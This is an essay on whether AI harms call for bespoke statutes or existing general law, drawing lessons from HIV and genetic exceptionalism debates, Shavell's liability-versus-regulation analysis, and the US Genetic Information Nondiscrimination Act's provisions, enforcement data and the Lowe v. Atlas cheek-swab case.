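# Should advanced AI be governed by special rules or by existing general law? Lessons from genetic information

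## The choice between special rules and general law

Two kinds of law deal with the harms of artificial intelligence (AI). General law applies whatever technology is involved. For example, parents who believe that a chatbot contributed to their child's suicide can sue its maker in tort, the centuries-old law of compensation for wrongful injury. Plaintiffs have filed several such suits, as Curl and Rozenshtein (2026) report in *Mapping AI Policy*, a primer for lawmakers. A special rule, or bespoke rule, applies only to a particular technology or kind of information. California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, requires large frontier developers, meaning companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, to publish safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents. Developers that do not comply face civil penalties, even if no model has ever hurt anyone.

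Lawyers call duties that apply before any harm *ex ante* and responses that come after harm *ex post*. Tort law is mainly ex post, though the prospect of paying damages also gives a company a reason to take care beforehand.

American state legislators introduced more than 1,200 AI bills in 2025, nearly double the previous year's number, and enacted almost 150. Curl and Rozenshtein complain that the single label "AI legislation" covers deepfakes, biased decision systems and rogue AI, which have little in common. How many of these harms needed a new statute is a separate question. Lawmakers and scholars began debating the same question about genetic information in the early 1990s. The special laws that followed, including the US Genetic Information Nondiscrimination Act of 2008 (GINA), have been in force long enough for us to assess their achievements and drawbacks.

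### The branches of general law

Tort has several branches. Negligence is liability for harm caused by failing to take reasonable care. For example, a driver who reads a text message and hits a cyclist must pay for the injury. Product liability falls on the makers and sellers of defective products. Some forms require no proof of carelessness, so a buyer burned by a defective kettle can recover damages even from a careful manufacturer. Public nuisance is an unreasonable interference with a right that the public shares, as when a factory's fumes make a town's streets unusable. A government can sue to stop the nuisance.

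Outside tort, consumer protection law forbids unfair and deceptive business practices, such as advertising a pill as a cure without evidence. Discrimination law forbids basing decisions on certain grounds, so an employer may not turn down an applicant because of race. Professional law sets the duties of people who need a licence to practise, and a lawyer who reveals a client's secrets can lose theirs.

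Tort law changes over time. Before the nineteenth century, most common law jurisdictions relied mainly on strict liability, under which whoever causes harm pays for it even if they were careful. Negligence then displaced strict liability, which returned in the twentieth century, most visibly for products, according to a reference entry on tort law hosted by FindLaw. Judges made much of that change case by case.

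### Three options

A legislature facing a new technology can leave general law as it is and let courts and agencies apply it, amend a general rule so that it clearly covers the technology, or write special rules for the technology.

California took the middle course with AB 1008, which amended the state's consumer privacy statute to clarify that it protects personal information in the output of AI systems. Tennessee similarly extended artists' existing publicity rights to AI-generated versions of their voices in the ELVIS Act. SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025, belong to the third group and place largely similar duties on frontier developers. Some statutes combine special rules with general law. Colorado's AI Act, as enacted in 2024, created a special regime for high-risk systems, but its central duty was "reasonable care", the long-standing standard in negligence law.

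The choice between special rules and general law is separate from the choice between acting before harm occurs (ex ante) and acting afterward (ex post), though the two are easily confused. Medical licensing is general law, and it applies before any patient is harmed. The Illinois Genetic Information Privacy Act of 1998 (GIPA) is a special rule, but individuals enforce it by suing after a violation. Acting before AI causes harm therefore does not necessarily require special rules for AI.

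*Distinguishing Predictive and Generative AI in Regulation* (Wang, Barocas and colleagues, 2025) describes the two sides of the present dispute. One side regards generative AI, which produces text, images and other content, as a new class of technology that needs new laws and institutions, perhaps its own agency. The other would strengthen existing frameworks, pointing out that regulators had applied sector-specific law to predictive systems in hiring, credit and housing for years before ChatGPT. The paper also identifies a difficulty in drafting special rules. The same generative model can write children's stories, draft contracts and screen job applicants, uses that have almost nothing in common except the model's technical properties. A rule for the technology as a whole therefore tends to rest on features such as computing power or model size, which are easy to measure but often poor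 proxies for harm. Wang and colleagues recommend regulating uses and effects instead, which leaves room for special statutes but favours narrow ones.

### Exceptionalism, from HIV to cyberspace

Exceptionalism is the view that something differs enough from similar things to need its own legal treatment. The word entered health policy through HIV. When an antibody test became available in the United States in 1985, there was no effective treatment, and a positive result exposed people to stigma and discrimination. Gay rights groups and their allies in public health won rules requiring counselling before the test and written consent, which other routine blood tests did not require. Ronald Bayer, a scholar of public health, used the phrase "HIV exceptionalism" in print in 1991.

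The special rules had a practical justification as well as a moral one. *The history of AIDS exceptionalism* (Smith and Whiteside, 2010) recounts officials' fear that compulsion would drive the epidemic underground. It credits the rights-based approach with helping to contain the disease, and reports that new American infections fell from about 130,000 in 1984 to about 60,000 in 1991. The decline does not show whether the testing rules caused it, because other things also changed in those years. The case for special rules weakened when effective drugs arrived in 1996, because undiagnosed patients now missed treatment. In 2006 the federal Centers for Disease Control and Prevention recommended routine testing from which patients could opt out, with no separate written consent. The recommendation could not repeal state laws, so states had to change their own, long after the main reason for those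 laws had weakened.

Genetics followed a similar path. In 1972 researchers at the Hastings Center, an American bioethics institute, proposed principles for all genetic screening programmes and wanted screening treated as human experimentation rather than routine care. The label "genetic exceptionalism" came into use only in the late 1990s, after the bioethicist Thomas Murray and others had disputed the claim that genetic information differs from other medical information. *Exceptionalism in Bioethics Debates* finds this delay typical, because critics introduce the label when they want to remove strict regulation that already exists. The article nonetheless defends exceptionalism as a temporary restriction on a field whose risks nobody yet understands, to be replaced by finer rules as knowledge grows. The defence is reasonable, but it assumes that somebody will lift the restriction, which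 can take a long time, as it did with the HIV statutes.

A similar argument arose over whether the internet needed its own law. Frank Easterbrook, a federal appeals judge, told a conference on the law of cyberspace that the subject made no more sense than a "law of the horse". In *Cyberspace and the Law of the Horse*, Easterbrook (1996) wrote that many cases involve people who sell horses, race them, get kicked by them or sue their veterinarians, but that anyone who wants to understand those cases should study contracts, property and torts. He argued that collecting the horse cases in one course would hide the principles that explain them.

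His second argument, which has held up well, was that tailoring law to computer networks was futile because whatever he knew about them would be out of date within five years. Copyright law had not yet caught up with the photocopier. Courts disagreed over whether researchers could copy journal articles, and the Supreme Court had once split evenly on the question. Mistakes in legislation were common, he said, and "never more so than when the technology is galloping forward". Interest groups made matters worse, as with the copyright statute's special provision for agricultural fairs.

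He began by advising legislatures to let people make their own arrangements, but he went on to recommend clearer rules, property rights where none existed (in internet domain names, for instance) and institutions through which people could bargain. If the nature of networks had made an author's right to control distribution unclear, he wrote, the law should be made clear again. Such a clarification would amend general law. He also wanted initial assignments of rights to be easy to reverse, since the first attempt might well be wrong.

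Lawrence Lessig, then a law professor at Harvard, replied three years later in *The Law of the Horse* (Lessig, 1999). His first example was the rule against selling pornography to children. The rule works tolerably well in a shop because the shopkeeper can see that a customer is a child, which legislators had never needed to think about, but a website operator in 1999 could not see this. His other example was a guard who follows a shopper and writes down every item the shopper looks at. The shopper would notice and could leave, but the same tracking was invisible online, so consent to it meant little.

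Lessig drew a general account of regulation from such cases. Four things constrain behaviour: law, social norms, markets and what he called architecture, the built environment that makes some acts easy and others impossible. In cyberspace the architecture is code, which people can rewrite. A legislature can therefore respond to a technical difference by changing the law, or by pushing for a change in the code so that the old law works again. Lessig was open to both general law and special rules. Against unsolicited bulk email, he suggested either using general trespass law or introducing a requirement to label the messages.

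The two positions are closer than they appear. Easterbrook gives good reasons to distrust a statute that depends on a forecast. His argument is less helpful when a general rule has stopped working because the technology removed a fact the rule relied on. In those cases, Lessig's method of identifying the fact and checking whether it still holds is better. The same test applies to claims that AI is autonomous or opaque, which matter legally only if an existing rule depends on the opposite being true.

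### When liability is enough

Even where a general rule still applies, the threat of a lawsuit may be too weak to make people careful. In *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (1984), Steven Shavell, an economist at Harvard Law School, compared tort liability with safety regulation as ways of controlling accident risk and identified four factors that determine which is preferable.

One factor is who knows more about the risk. Liability leaves the choice of precautions to whoever runs the activity, which is sensible if that party understands the risk and the cost of reducing it better than an official could. An ill-informed regulator will demand too much or too little. Regulation has the advantage when a public authority knows more, as it may about a chemical whose effects appear only in large studies that no single user would pay for.

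Ability to pay also matters. A company that might cause harm far beyond the value of its assets, which lawyers call judgment-proof, has no financial reason to worry about damages it could not pay. A safety requirement enforced in advance does not depend on the company's assets in the same way.

Not every injurer is sued, either, and liability deters less when a suit is less likely. Victims may not know what hurt them, or that they were hurt at all. An illness may take decades to appear or have several possible causes, and a loss spread over many people may be too small for any one of them to justify the legal fees.

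Liability usually costs less to administer than regulation. Courts and lawyers act only after harm has happened, whereas a regulator has to write rules and check compliance across a whole industry, including firms that would never have injured anyone. *Product Safety Regulation and the Law of Torts* (1994), published by the US National Academy of Engineering, considers tort the better tool for very improbable events for this reason. But if an improbable event causes enormous harm, the firm responsible may be unable to pay for it, which favours regulation. And where pollution affects millions of people, measuring each person's loss in court can cost far more than regulating chimneys.

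Shavell concluded that societies are broadly rational in leaving ordinary accidents mainly to tort and regulating serious hazards to health and the environment directly. A companion paper, *A Model of the Optimal Use of Liability and Safety Regulation*, also from 1984, found that neither tool is sufficient alone. Regulators lack perfect information, and liability is weaker when those who cause harm might escape suit or payment, so using both together is generally better. Existing institutions already mix them. The National Academy of Engineering volume observes that American courts have turned themselves into something like small regulatory agencies in cases over toxic substances, defective products and medical malpractice.

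Shavell's framework concerns accidents, so it fits some disputes better than others. A ban on genetic discrimination, for example, may aim to reduce injury, but also to promote fairness or reassure people who would otherwise avoid a test. Curl and Rozenshtein add considerations that matter for AI in particular. Prevention is worth more when harm is fast or irreversible, since a court cannot rerun an election. But it requires lawmakers to predict the harm, which is difficult for a technology with so many uses. The two approaches also differ in who pays first. Developers pay for compliance with preventive rules and usually pass the expense to customers, while under liability the victim bears the loss until a court orders someone else to pay.

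### Four questions for each case

The case for a special rule depends on a comparison with the law already in force, and four questions organise that comparison.

A useful explanation of what is different names a particular fact, such as the shopkeeper's view of the customer, and an existing rule that depends on it, because novelty alone is not enough to justify special rules.

What did existing law already do? The answer includes how courts and agencies handled cases brought under old rules, and the gaps that Shavell's factors predict, where victims cannot trace their injury to its cause or the injurer cannot pay.

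A special statute can create a new duty or a new way to enforce an existing one. It can also restate an existing duty, which may still be useful if people did not know they were protected.

The visible burdens of a special rule are compliance and litigation. Less visibly, people give up useful activities and dispute what the rule covers, such as whether a family medical history counts as genetic information or a spreadsheet formula counts as AI. People the rule doesn't cover can suffer the same harm and get no help from it.

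## Is genetic information different from other medical information?

The Human Genome Project began in 1990 to read all of human DNA, and it also paid for research into the legal and social consequences. Two groups that grew out of this work asked whether genetic information needed special legal protection and reached opposite conclusions.

### The case for special treatment

George Annas, a health lawyer at Boston University, and two colleagues set out a model federal statute in *The Genetic Privacy Act and Commentary* (Annas, Glantz and Roche, 1995). They compared a person's DNA to a "future diary", a private document about their likely health, written in a code that scientists were learning to read.

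Hardly anyone knows what is in their own genes, so an insurer or employer who obtained a sample could learn about a person's probable future before that person did. The sample would also reveal something about the person's parents, siblings and children. Because DNA is stable, a stored sample yields more information as science advances. Governments have also used genetic information and misinformation to persecute people they considered unfit. Nazi Germany was the worst case, but more than thirty American states also passed eugenic laws. *The law of genetic privacy* (Clayton, Evans and colleagues, 2019) records two further claims from the early debate, that a person's genes never change and that DNA can serve as a unique identifier.

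Annas and his co-authors had planned to regulate only DNA databanks, but gave that up because anyone can collect DNA from hair on a barber's floor or saliva on a stamp. With a few exceptions, such as police identification, their draft required written authorisation before anyone took or analysed an identifiable sample, and it let people order the sample's destruction. Legislators had introduced the draft in six states by spring 1995, according to *Genetic Privacy Act Introduced* (Human Genome News, 1995). Annas kept using the diary comparison, though he acknowledged in *The Limits of State Laws to Protect Genetic Information* that metaphors "both inform and misinform".

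### The Task Force that changed its mind

The other group, the Task Force on Genetic Information and Insurance, started work in 1991. Insurers wanted to treat a genetic predisposition like an existing illness. They defended this as "actuarial fairness", the principle that customers should pay according to the claims they are likely to make. It seems reasonable to charge a shopkeeper more for fire insurance after several small fires, but in health insurance the same principle means that the people most likely to need care pay the most for cover or cannot buy it at all.

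Thomas Murray, in *Is Genetic Exceptionalism Past Its Sell-By Date?* (2019), recalled that the Task Force had set out to show how genetic information differed from other health information, and wrote, "We failed." The members examined each argument and found none convincing for health insurance. Their 1993 report recommended that nobody lose health coverage because of information about past, present or future health, genetic or otherwise.

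Murray later named the opposing view "genetic exceptionalism" and identified three arguments for it, namely that genetic information can predict a person's future health, that it also concerns relatives, and that it can be used to discriminate. He accepted that all three concerns were real but denied that they were unique to genetic information. Annas and his colleagues had written that genetic information is uniquely powerful "to the extent that we accord special status to our genes". Murray replied that society could choose not to give genes that status.

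### Testing the features one by one

The most thorough comparison came from Sonia Suter, a law professor trained in human genetics who called herself a "reformed" genetics exceptionalist. In *The Allure and Peril of Genetics Exceptionalism* (2001), she looked for a non-genetic counterpart to each feature of genetic information.

Prediction matters most to insurers, and Huntington's disease is the exceptionalists' best example. It is a fatal brain disorder caused by extra repeats of a short DNA sequence in a single gene. Most people have 10 to 20 repeats. *Genotype Discrimination* (2001), by the Stanford law professor Henry Greely, reported that nobody with more than 38 was known to have escaped the disease, except by dying of something else first. There was no significant treatment, and patients declined for about fifteen years before dying. No cholesterol reading predicts illness with anything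 close to that certainty, but a positive HIV test did before 1996, when infection led almost inevitably to AIDS.

Huntington's is also unusual among genetic conditions. By Greely's figures, harmful variants of the BRCA1 and BRCA2 genes raise a woman's lifetime risk of breast cancer from roughly 10% to between 50% and 85%, so some carriers never develop it. Most genetic influences on common diseases are far weaker. Greely imagined learning that his own risk of diabetes was 8% instead of 5%, and his risk of heart disease 12% instead of 15%. Such information is much more like a cholesterol reading than a Huntington's test.

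Relatives have a strong interest in a Huntington's result, because each child of an affected parent has a 50% chance of inheriting the disease. They also have an interest in a tuberculosis diagnosis. Suter points out that tort law had already dealt with both situations. In 1919, a Minnesota court held that a doctor had a duty to warn a scarlet fever patient's parents about the risk of caring for her. In 1996, a New Jersey court extended the duty to inherited risks and saw "no essential difference" between a genetic threat and the threat of infection.

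Other kinds of information share the remaining features too. A person can carry a virus or an early tumour without knowing it. Fingerprints and iris scans also identify people, and most of a person's DNA does not, because any two people share more than 99.9% of it. Although genes don't change, their effects can. Phenylketonuria (PKU), an inherited disorder, causes severe intellectual disability unless the child follows a special diet from an early age. People also can't change some non-genetic facts, such as how long they breathed asbestos or what they were exposed to in the womb.

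Annas's point about stored samples is harder to answer. A cholesterol reading from 1995 shows only the patient's cholesterol at that time, whereas a laboratory can test a DNA sample from 1995 for variants that nobody understood then. Suter replies that experts have also examined the bones of the explorer Meriwether Lewis for signs of syphilis, but clinics rarely store people's bones. Rules that protect what a doctor has written down do not obviously cover information that nobody has yet extracted from a sample. This difference supports special rules for collecting and keeping samples. It doesn't explain why an insurer should be free to use a cholesterol reading but not a BRCA result.

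The history of eugenics explains why people fear the misuse of genetic information, but it is a poor guide to drafting laws. Officials sterilised people decades before anyone could test DNA, so a law covering only DNA tests would not have stopped them. Other medical information can also expose people to stigma and discrimination, as it has for people with HIV or mental illness.

A more sophisticated argument for treating genetic information as different rests on its combination of features. The legal scholar Ruth Wilkinson describes the debate in *Genetic information* (2010). Sarata, in a 2008 report for the US Congress, conceded that each feature appears elsewhere but argued that the combination sets genetic information apart. Green and Botkin had argued in a medical journal in 2003 that combining features makes no difference if none of them is special. Sarata's position is logically sound,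 since a combination can be rare even when its parts are common. But a Huntington's test has nearly all the features, while most genetic results have only a few, and an HIV test in 1990 had more of them than a typical genetic test has now. A legislature worried about the combination would do better to write a rule for hidden, highly predictive and untreatable conditions, whatever their cause.

### What counts as genetic

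The health law specialist Mark Rothstein argued in *Genetic Exceptionalism and Legislative Pragmatism* (2005) that a genetic statute needs a compelling reason to exist, a precise definition of "genetic", and an inexpensive way to separate genetic from other information in medical records. He thought existing statutes met none of these requirements.

Family history is the hardest information to classify. Some early state laws covered only the results of DNA tests, so an insurer could still turn away a healthy applicant whose father had died of Huntington's disease. Other states included inherited traits and "gene products", such as proteins. Read literally, those definitions cover eye colour and height, as well as much of the family history that insurers had always used to set prices. Congress later included family history in GINA, the 2008 federal ban on genetic discrimination.

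Genes and environment both contribute to almost every disease, so there is no clear scientific boundary between genetic and non-genetic diseases. Suter contrasts AIDS, which a virus causes, with PKU, a textbook genetic disorder. A patient's genes affect how fast AIDS progresses, and whether PKU causes symptoms depends on diet. Cancer and heart disease, which worry far more people, lie somewhere in between.

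Protein tests raise a similar problem. A US task force's definition of genetic testing includes the analysis of proteins and certain metabolites if the aim is to detect heritable disease. A blood test for the substance that builds up in PKU therefore counts as genetic, even though it doesn't analyze DNA. The same protein measurement could count as genetic or not, depending on what the doctor was looking for.

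Risk scores are even harder to classify. Suppose a hospital combines a hundred gene variants, a breast scan and the patient's age into one number, and an insurer sees only that number. If the number counts as genetic information, adding one gene variant to an ordinary risk score brings the whole score under the special rule. If it does not count, anyone can avoid the rule by combining a genetic result with a scan.

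Even a good definition of genetic information can be hard to apply to medical records. Rothstein describes files that dozens of doctors have added to over decades, with genetic details scattered throughout. Clerks can't easily separate out those details, so providers often send the whole file even when a request excludes genetic information. In most states, employers could demand an applicant's complete records after making a conditional job offer. They could lawfully obtain genetic information that state laws forbade them to use, so people at risk still had reason to avoid being tested.

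### Equal risks, unequal protection

Suter's main objection is that a special law treats people with similar risks differently. She imagines two women buying their own health insurance. Jeannie has tested positive for a BRCA1 variant, and Eve has a raised risk of cancer from heavy asbestos exposure. Under a typical genetic discrimination law, the insurer may not charge Jeannie more, but it may charge Eve more or refuse to cover her. Eve then pays for her own risk and, through her premiums, for part of Jeannie's.

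The burden also falls unevenly between social classes. Genetic risks occur at every income level, but exposure to lead, pollution and hazardous waste is more common among poor people and minorities. Suter argues that genetic discrimination mainly worried people who could already afford testing and had jobs and insurance to lose. Under a law that addresses only this concern, the least advantaged people help pay for the protection, but their own environmental risks are not covered.

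Wilkinson found the same unfairness between two people at equal risk of the same disease. An agreement between the British government and insurers let applicants for life insurance of up to £500,000 withhold predictive genetic test results, but insurers could still ask about family history. In her example, Anna smokes, is overweight and has a family history of heart disease. Bertha has none of these risk factors but has tested positive for a genetic predisposition that makes her risk equal to Anna's. Yet Anna pays more than the average customer and Bertha pays less.

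These examples support protecting Eve and Anna too, since removing Jeannie's protection would help neither of them. Suter preferred the model of the federal medical privacy regulations under the Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act of 1996 (HIPAA), which cover all identifiable health information held by insurers and healthcare providers. Annas and his co-authors had themselves given a reason for that approach when they noted, in a footnote to their proposal, that the law did not adequately protect even ordinary medical records.

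A special status for genetics can also affect medical care where no statute requires it. *‘Why Don't We Get Counselling?’* (Davies 2025), titled after a patient's question, compares two sets of guidelines from the National Institute for Health and Care Excellence, which advises the health service in England. One covers BRCA variants, and the other covers Barrett's oesophagus, a change in the lining of the gullet that can precede cancer and that doctors confirm by examining tissue under a microscope. People considering a BRCA test receive counselling beforehand, preferably in two sessions, and can choose not to find out. Barrett's patients get a consultation after the diagnosis but no specialist counselling, and doctors do not routinely warn them before an endoscopy that it might reveal the condition.

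Davies considers several explanations. The risk of cancer is much higher for BRCA1 (65% to 85% by age 70) than for Barrett's (a lifetime risk of at most about 12.5%), but research has repeatedly found that patients' anxiety does not track their statistical risk. Barrett's patients also worry about their relatives. Because Barrett's is associated with acid reflux, doctors may assume that an ordinary appointment about symptoms will deal with patients' fears. Davies attributes much of the remaining difference to the history of genetic testing, which arrived as a new technology and attracted a great deal of ethical research, while endoscopy and pathology did not.

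The historical explanations are plausible, but a comparison of two guidelines cannot establish them, and Davies presents them as speculative. Part of the difference in consent is also practical, because a BRCA test looks for one thing while an endoscopy can find many. The case for offering Barrett's patients counselling is stronger. If counselling helps people cope with a cancer risk, it may well help these patients too, though nobody has yet shown that it does.

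### When a special law may still be reasonable

Greely agreed with much of this criticism but still supported a federal statute. He estimated that only 10 to 20 million Americans bought, or would have liked to buy, health insurance priced on individual medical risk. Employers and public programmes covered most of the others regardless of their health. Well-documented cases of genetic discrimination were rare. He had once argued that the cost of health benefits would give employers a strong incentive to avoid workers with bad genetic prospects. He later concluded that this incentive would matter only in uncommon cases such as Huntington's disease, because workers change jobs often and few genes predict large costs.

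Even so, he wanted Congress to prohibit some uses of genetic information by employers and health insurers, in a law "carefully crafted, and narrowly argued". He cared about the arguments because exaggerated claims for a law could do more harm than good.

Fear of discrimination is a reason to legislate even if discrimination is rare. Francis Collins, who then led the federal genome institute, told a Senate committee in 1998 that nearly a third of women at high risk of breast and ovarian cancer had refused to join a genetic study because they feared discrimination or loss of privacy. A law that reassured such women could improve their health even if it prevented no discrimination. This argument depends on people knowing about the law and believing that it works. It does not require genetic information to be unique, because it also applies to other tests that people avoid out of fear.

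Rothstein preferred general laws on access to insurance and on employers' use of health information. But he recognised that legislatures often could not pass them, so he set conditions for accepting a law specific to genetic information as second best. The law must meet a demonstrated need, do some good, and avoid side effects on medical care, research and the legitimate interests of insurers and employers. It must also not delay a better law, and legislators and the public must understand that it is incomplete.

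Many statutes did not meet this standard. Several states, for example, allowed life insurers to use genetic test results only where actuarial evidence justified it, but every state's unfair trade practice law already required that for any test. Politicians who have just announced a new protection also have little reason to point out its gaps.

The condition about delay is the hardest to judge. Suter doubted that protection for genetic information would spread to other medical information, because a special law strengthens the belief that genes are different. Rothstein saw evidence both ways. States that created DNA databases for the police kept expanding them, but legislators seldom returned to the genetic privacy laws they had passed in the 1990s. Clayton, Rothstein and colleagues note that Congress banned all health-based discrimination in health insurance in 2010, two years after GINA.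 The special law evidently did not prevent the general one, but it may not have helped either, since the 2010 ban was part of a much larger reform of American health insurance.

Wilkinson warns critics of exceptionalism against assuming that a general rule will be easy to write. At a seminar of Britain's Human Genetics Commission, Ron Zimmern had argued that lawmakers should tackle discrimination in general and not single out genetics, an approach Wilkinson calls "legislating for fairness". She asks how a court would apply it to Edward, a hypothetical applicant who cannot get life insurance because he has a predisposition to a disease that destroys mental and motor function after the age of 70. He says the refusal is unfair to him, and the insurer says that covering him would be unfair to the company. An actuary and a follower of the philosopher John Rawls, who gave priority to the worst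 off, would decide the case differently. The judge would have to choose a theory of fairness, and until then neither side could know what the law required.

She is right about insurance, where companies need to know in advance what information they may use to set prices. Vagueness does less damage elsewhere, as with the "reasonable care" standard in negligence. She suggests a rule forbidding insurers to refuse cover for listed reasons, which might include genetic predispositions, family history and current illness. Such a rule is precise and covers more than genetics, but to write it lawmakers must first decide which risks people should share. They can avoid that question if they pass a special genetic law or appeal vaguely to fairness.

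By 2019 Murray wanted to retire "genetic exceptionalism," the phrase he had made famous. He wrote that it had helped counter the idea that genes dictate a person's future, but that people had since used it in so many ways that it had lost its meaning. He now thought that the importance of a genetic difference depends on the decision at hand. He gave the example of a newborn with a BRCA1 variant. The family connection is critical when a doctor is deciding whether to tell the baby's mother that she may be at risk herself, but it matters much less when an insurer is deciding whether to pay for breast cancer treatment.

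## The federal ban on genetic discrimination

President George W. Bush signed the Genetic Information Nondiscrimination Act (GINA) on 21 May 2008, thirteen years after members of Congress introduced the first bill of its kind. The law's sponsors called it the first civil rights act of the 21st century, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Genetic Information Nondiscrimination Act of 2008 (GINA)*. Title I covers health insurance and Title II covers employment.

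The stated aims of the *Genetic Information Nondiscrimination Act of 2008* (U.S. Congress, 2008) were to prohibit discrimination and to relieve the fear of it so that people would take genetic tests and join research. The findings at the start of the Act cite the state sterilisation laws, beginning with Indiana's in 1907, and the compulsory screening of African Americans for sickle cell anaemia in the early 1970s. Their only recent workplace example is from the Lawrence Berkeley Laboratory in California, where a court had already ruled for the employees under older law.

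The laboratory's employees said it had tested their blood and urine for syphilis, pregnancy and sickle cell trait without telling them. In 1998 a federal appeals court let them sue for invasion of privacy and for race and sex discrimination. It rejected their claim under the Americans with Disabilities Act (ADA), the main disability discrimination law, because the ADA allowed employers to carry out medical examinations of any scope after making a job offer. The ADA gave more protection to people already in work. In 2001 the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces federal employment discrimination law, used it to sue a railway that had secretly run genetic tests on workers with wrist injuries. The railway later paid $2.2 million.

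Health insurance law also had gaps. Since 1996, HIPAA had stopped employers' health plans from excluding individual workers, or charging them more than their colleagues, because of genetic information. But an insurer could still raise the premium for the whole workforce, and people who bought their own insurance had little federal protection. Many states had passed genetic discrimination laws, which Congress described as a confusing patchwork.

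### What the Act forbids

Title I bars health insurers and employers' health plans from using genetic information to decide who is eligible or what they pay. They may not ask anyone to take a genetic test, or seek genetic information before a person enrols. A doctor can still recommend a test. An insurer can look at the result when deciding whether to pay for a treatment that depends on it, but may request only the minimum information it needs. A plan that breaks the rules faces a penalty of $100 a day for each person affected.

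Title II covers employers with at least fifteen workers, as well as unions and employment agencies. An employer may not hire, fire, pay or promote on the basis of genetic information. A separate provision forbids employers from requesting, requiring or buying the information, even if they never use it. The exceptions include questions that reveal family history by accident, voluntary wellness programmes, requests for leave to care for a sick relative, and the monitoring of workers exposed to toxic substances.

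This ban on collection was the larger change for employment. Someone turned down for a job rarely learns why, so a rule against using information is hard to enforce, whereas a question on a medical form is easy to prove. The ban also addresses Rothstein's complaint about the records employers could demand after a job offer.

The definition of genetic information has three main parts: a person's own genetic tests, the genetic tests of family members, and diseases that have appeared in family members. Family members include relatives up to the fourth degree, such as a first cousin's child, and dependants, such as a spouse or an adopted child, who may share none of the person's relevant genes. Asking for genetic counselling or taking part in research that includes genetic testing also counts as genetic information, so an insurer can't treat either as a warning sign.

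Under the Act, a genetic test is an analysis of DNA, RNA, chromosomes, proteins or metabolites that detects genotypes, mutations or chromosomal changes. The definition excludes protein and metabolite tests that detect none of these, such as an ordinary cholesterol test.

### Where protection stops

The definition does not include a disease that has appeared in the person concerned. A woman's BRCA1 result is genetic information, but her breast cancer is not, even if the variant caused it, though her cancer is genetic information about her sister. If both sisters are in the same employer's group plan, the Act lets the insurer raise the employer's premium because of the woman's cancer, but not raise it further on the theory that her sister is now a greater risk.

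The EEOC's case against Dollar General, a chain of discount shops, can be used to compare two people at equal risk. The company gave applicants for warehouse jobs in Alabama a medical examination after offering them work. According to the EEOC (2025), applicants had to say whether relatives had had cancer, diabetes or heart disease, and the company withdrew offers from people whose blood pressure exceeded 160/100.

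Suppose two job applicants, Nora and Paul, are equally likely to have a heart attack in the next ten years. Nora's father and brother both had heart attacks young, and Paul's blood pressure is 165/100. The Genetic Information Nondiscrimination Act (GINA) forbids the employer to ask Nora about her father's health. If it asks, she has a claim whether or not she gets the job. GINA does not protect Paul, because his high blood pressure is his own medical condition. He has to rely on the Americans with Disabilities Act (ADA) and show that the employer's blood pressure cut-off excluded people with disabilities who could do the work safely.

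The EEOC brought both kinds of claim, one for 498 applicants who were asked about their families and the other for applicants who had lost offers. Dollar General settled for $1 million in 2023. So general law protected people like Paul, but it required a harder argument. If Nora develops heart disease, she loses GINA's protection for that condition and needs the same argument.

In health insurance, the difference between them was greater at first. When GINA took effect, an insurer selling policies to individuals could, in most states, charge Paul more or turn him away. It could not do either to Nora because of her family history, though it could once she became ill. Suter had predicted this kind of unequal treatment in 2001, and a broader definition of "genetic" would not have removed it.

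### How often people use it

A worker who wants to sue under Title II must first file a charge with the EEOC. In fiscal year 2010, the first in which the employment rules applied, the agency received 201 charges that mentioned GINA. The EEOC's *Genetic Information Non-Discrimination Act (GINA) Charge Data* (2021) lists 238 charges for 2016, 206, 220 and 209 for the next three years, and 440 for 2020. By 2023 the number had fallen to 361.

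Disability charges are far more common. Insurance Journal (2016) and Claims Journal (2018) published the EEOC's figures for 2015 and 2017, and the agency's own report covers 2023.

| Fiscal year | GINA charges | Disability charges | Disability charges per GINA charge |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2015 | 257 | 26,968 | 105 |
| 2017 | 206 | 26,838 | 130 |
| 2023 | 361 | 29,160 | 81 |

A single charge can allege several kinds of discrimination, so some of these charges appear in both columns.

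The sums recovered are also small. Between 2016 and 2020 the EEOC obtained about $2.8 million, before any lawsuit, for people whose charges included a GINA claim, out of more than $1.7 billion for all charges. It found no reasonable cause to continue in 66% of the GINA charges it closed in 2016 and 54% in 2020. Over the same period, the share that ended in the worker's favour or that the agency considered well founded doubled to 31%.

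Law360's *EEOC Genetic Bias Charges Spiked While Pandemic Raged* noted that the jump in 2020 coincided with the pandemic. A likely cause is that employers screening staff for COVID-19 asked whether any of their relatives had it. The EEOC advised employers that this question would break the law, because the Act counts a relative's disease as genetic information, and recommended asking about contact with any infected person instead. If this explains the increase, many of the new charges concerned a contagious disease and had little to do with anyone's genes.

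The EEOC's larger GINA settlements also involve older laws. Founders Pavilion, a nursing and rehabilitation centre, paid $370,000 in 2014 to settle the agency's first class action under GINA. It had allegedly asked applicants for their family medical history, but the lawsuit also accused it of discriminating against disabled and pregnant women. In 2024 the EEOC settled with Factor One Source Pharmacy for $515,000 under GINA and the ADA. The pharmacy had sought out workers with haemophilia in the family because it wanted to sell them the expensive drugs, and it allegedly dismissed those who bought their medicine elsewhere. Advocates of laws against genetic discrimination had expected employers to avoid such families, but GINA's general wording also covered an employer that sought them out.

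### The warehouse case

*Lowe v. Atlas Logistics Group Retail Services (Atlanta), LLC*, decided by the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Georgia in 2015, was the first GINA lawsuit to reach a trial, and it did not involve disease. Atlas ran warehouses for grocery products, and someone had repeatedly defecated in one of them. To identify the culprit, the company asked some of its employees, including Jack Lowe and Dennis Reynolds, for cheek swabs and sent the samples to a laboratory. The ABA Journal's *Employer's search for 'devious defecator' backfires after suspects sue under genetic privacy law* reported that the test ruled both men out. They sued.

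Atlas argued that GINA covered only tests that reveal a person's health information. Its lawyer told Courthouse News that the company had obtained "absolutely no genetic code information" from the samples. Judge Amy Totenberg ruled for the two men in May 2015. Her decision means that the ban on collecting genetic information extends to information unrelated to disease risk, as the law firm Venable explained in *GINA and the Case of the "Devious Defecator"* (2015).

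The text of the Act supports her. The definition of a genetic test refers to detecting genotypes and does not mention health. Congress also wrote an exception for forensic laboratories that use their own employees' DNA markers to check for contaminated samples. Those laboratories would have little need for this exception if identity tests fell outside the Act.

Liability was already settled, so the jury decided only the amount of damages. On 22 June 2015 it awarded $475,000 for emotional distress and $1.75 million in punitive damages, a total of $2.225 million. But the Act caps these damages at a combined $300,000 per plaintiff, as Constangy, a firm that represents employers, pointed out. The two men could therefore receive at most $600,000, about 27% of the verdict.

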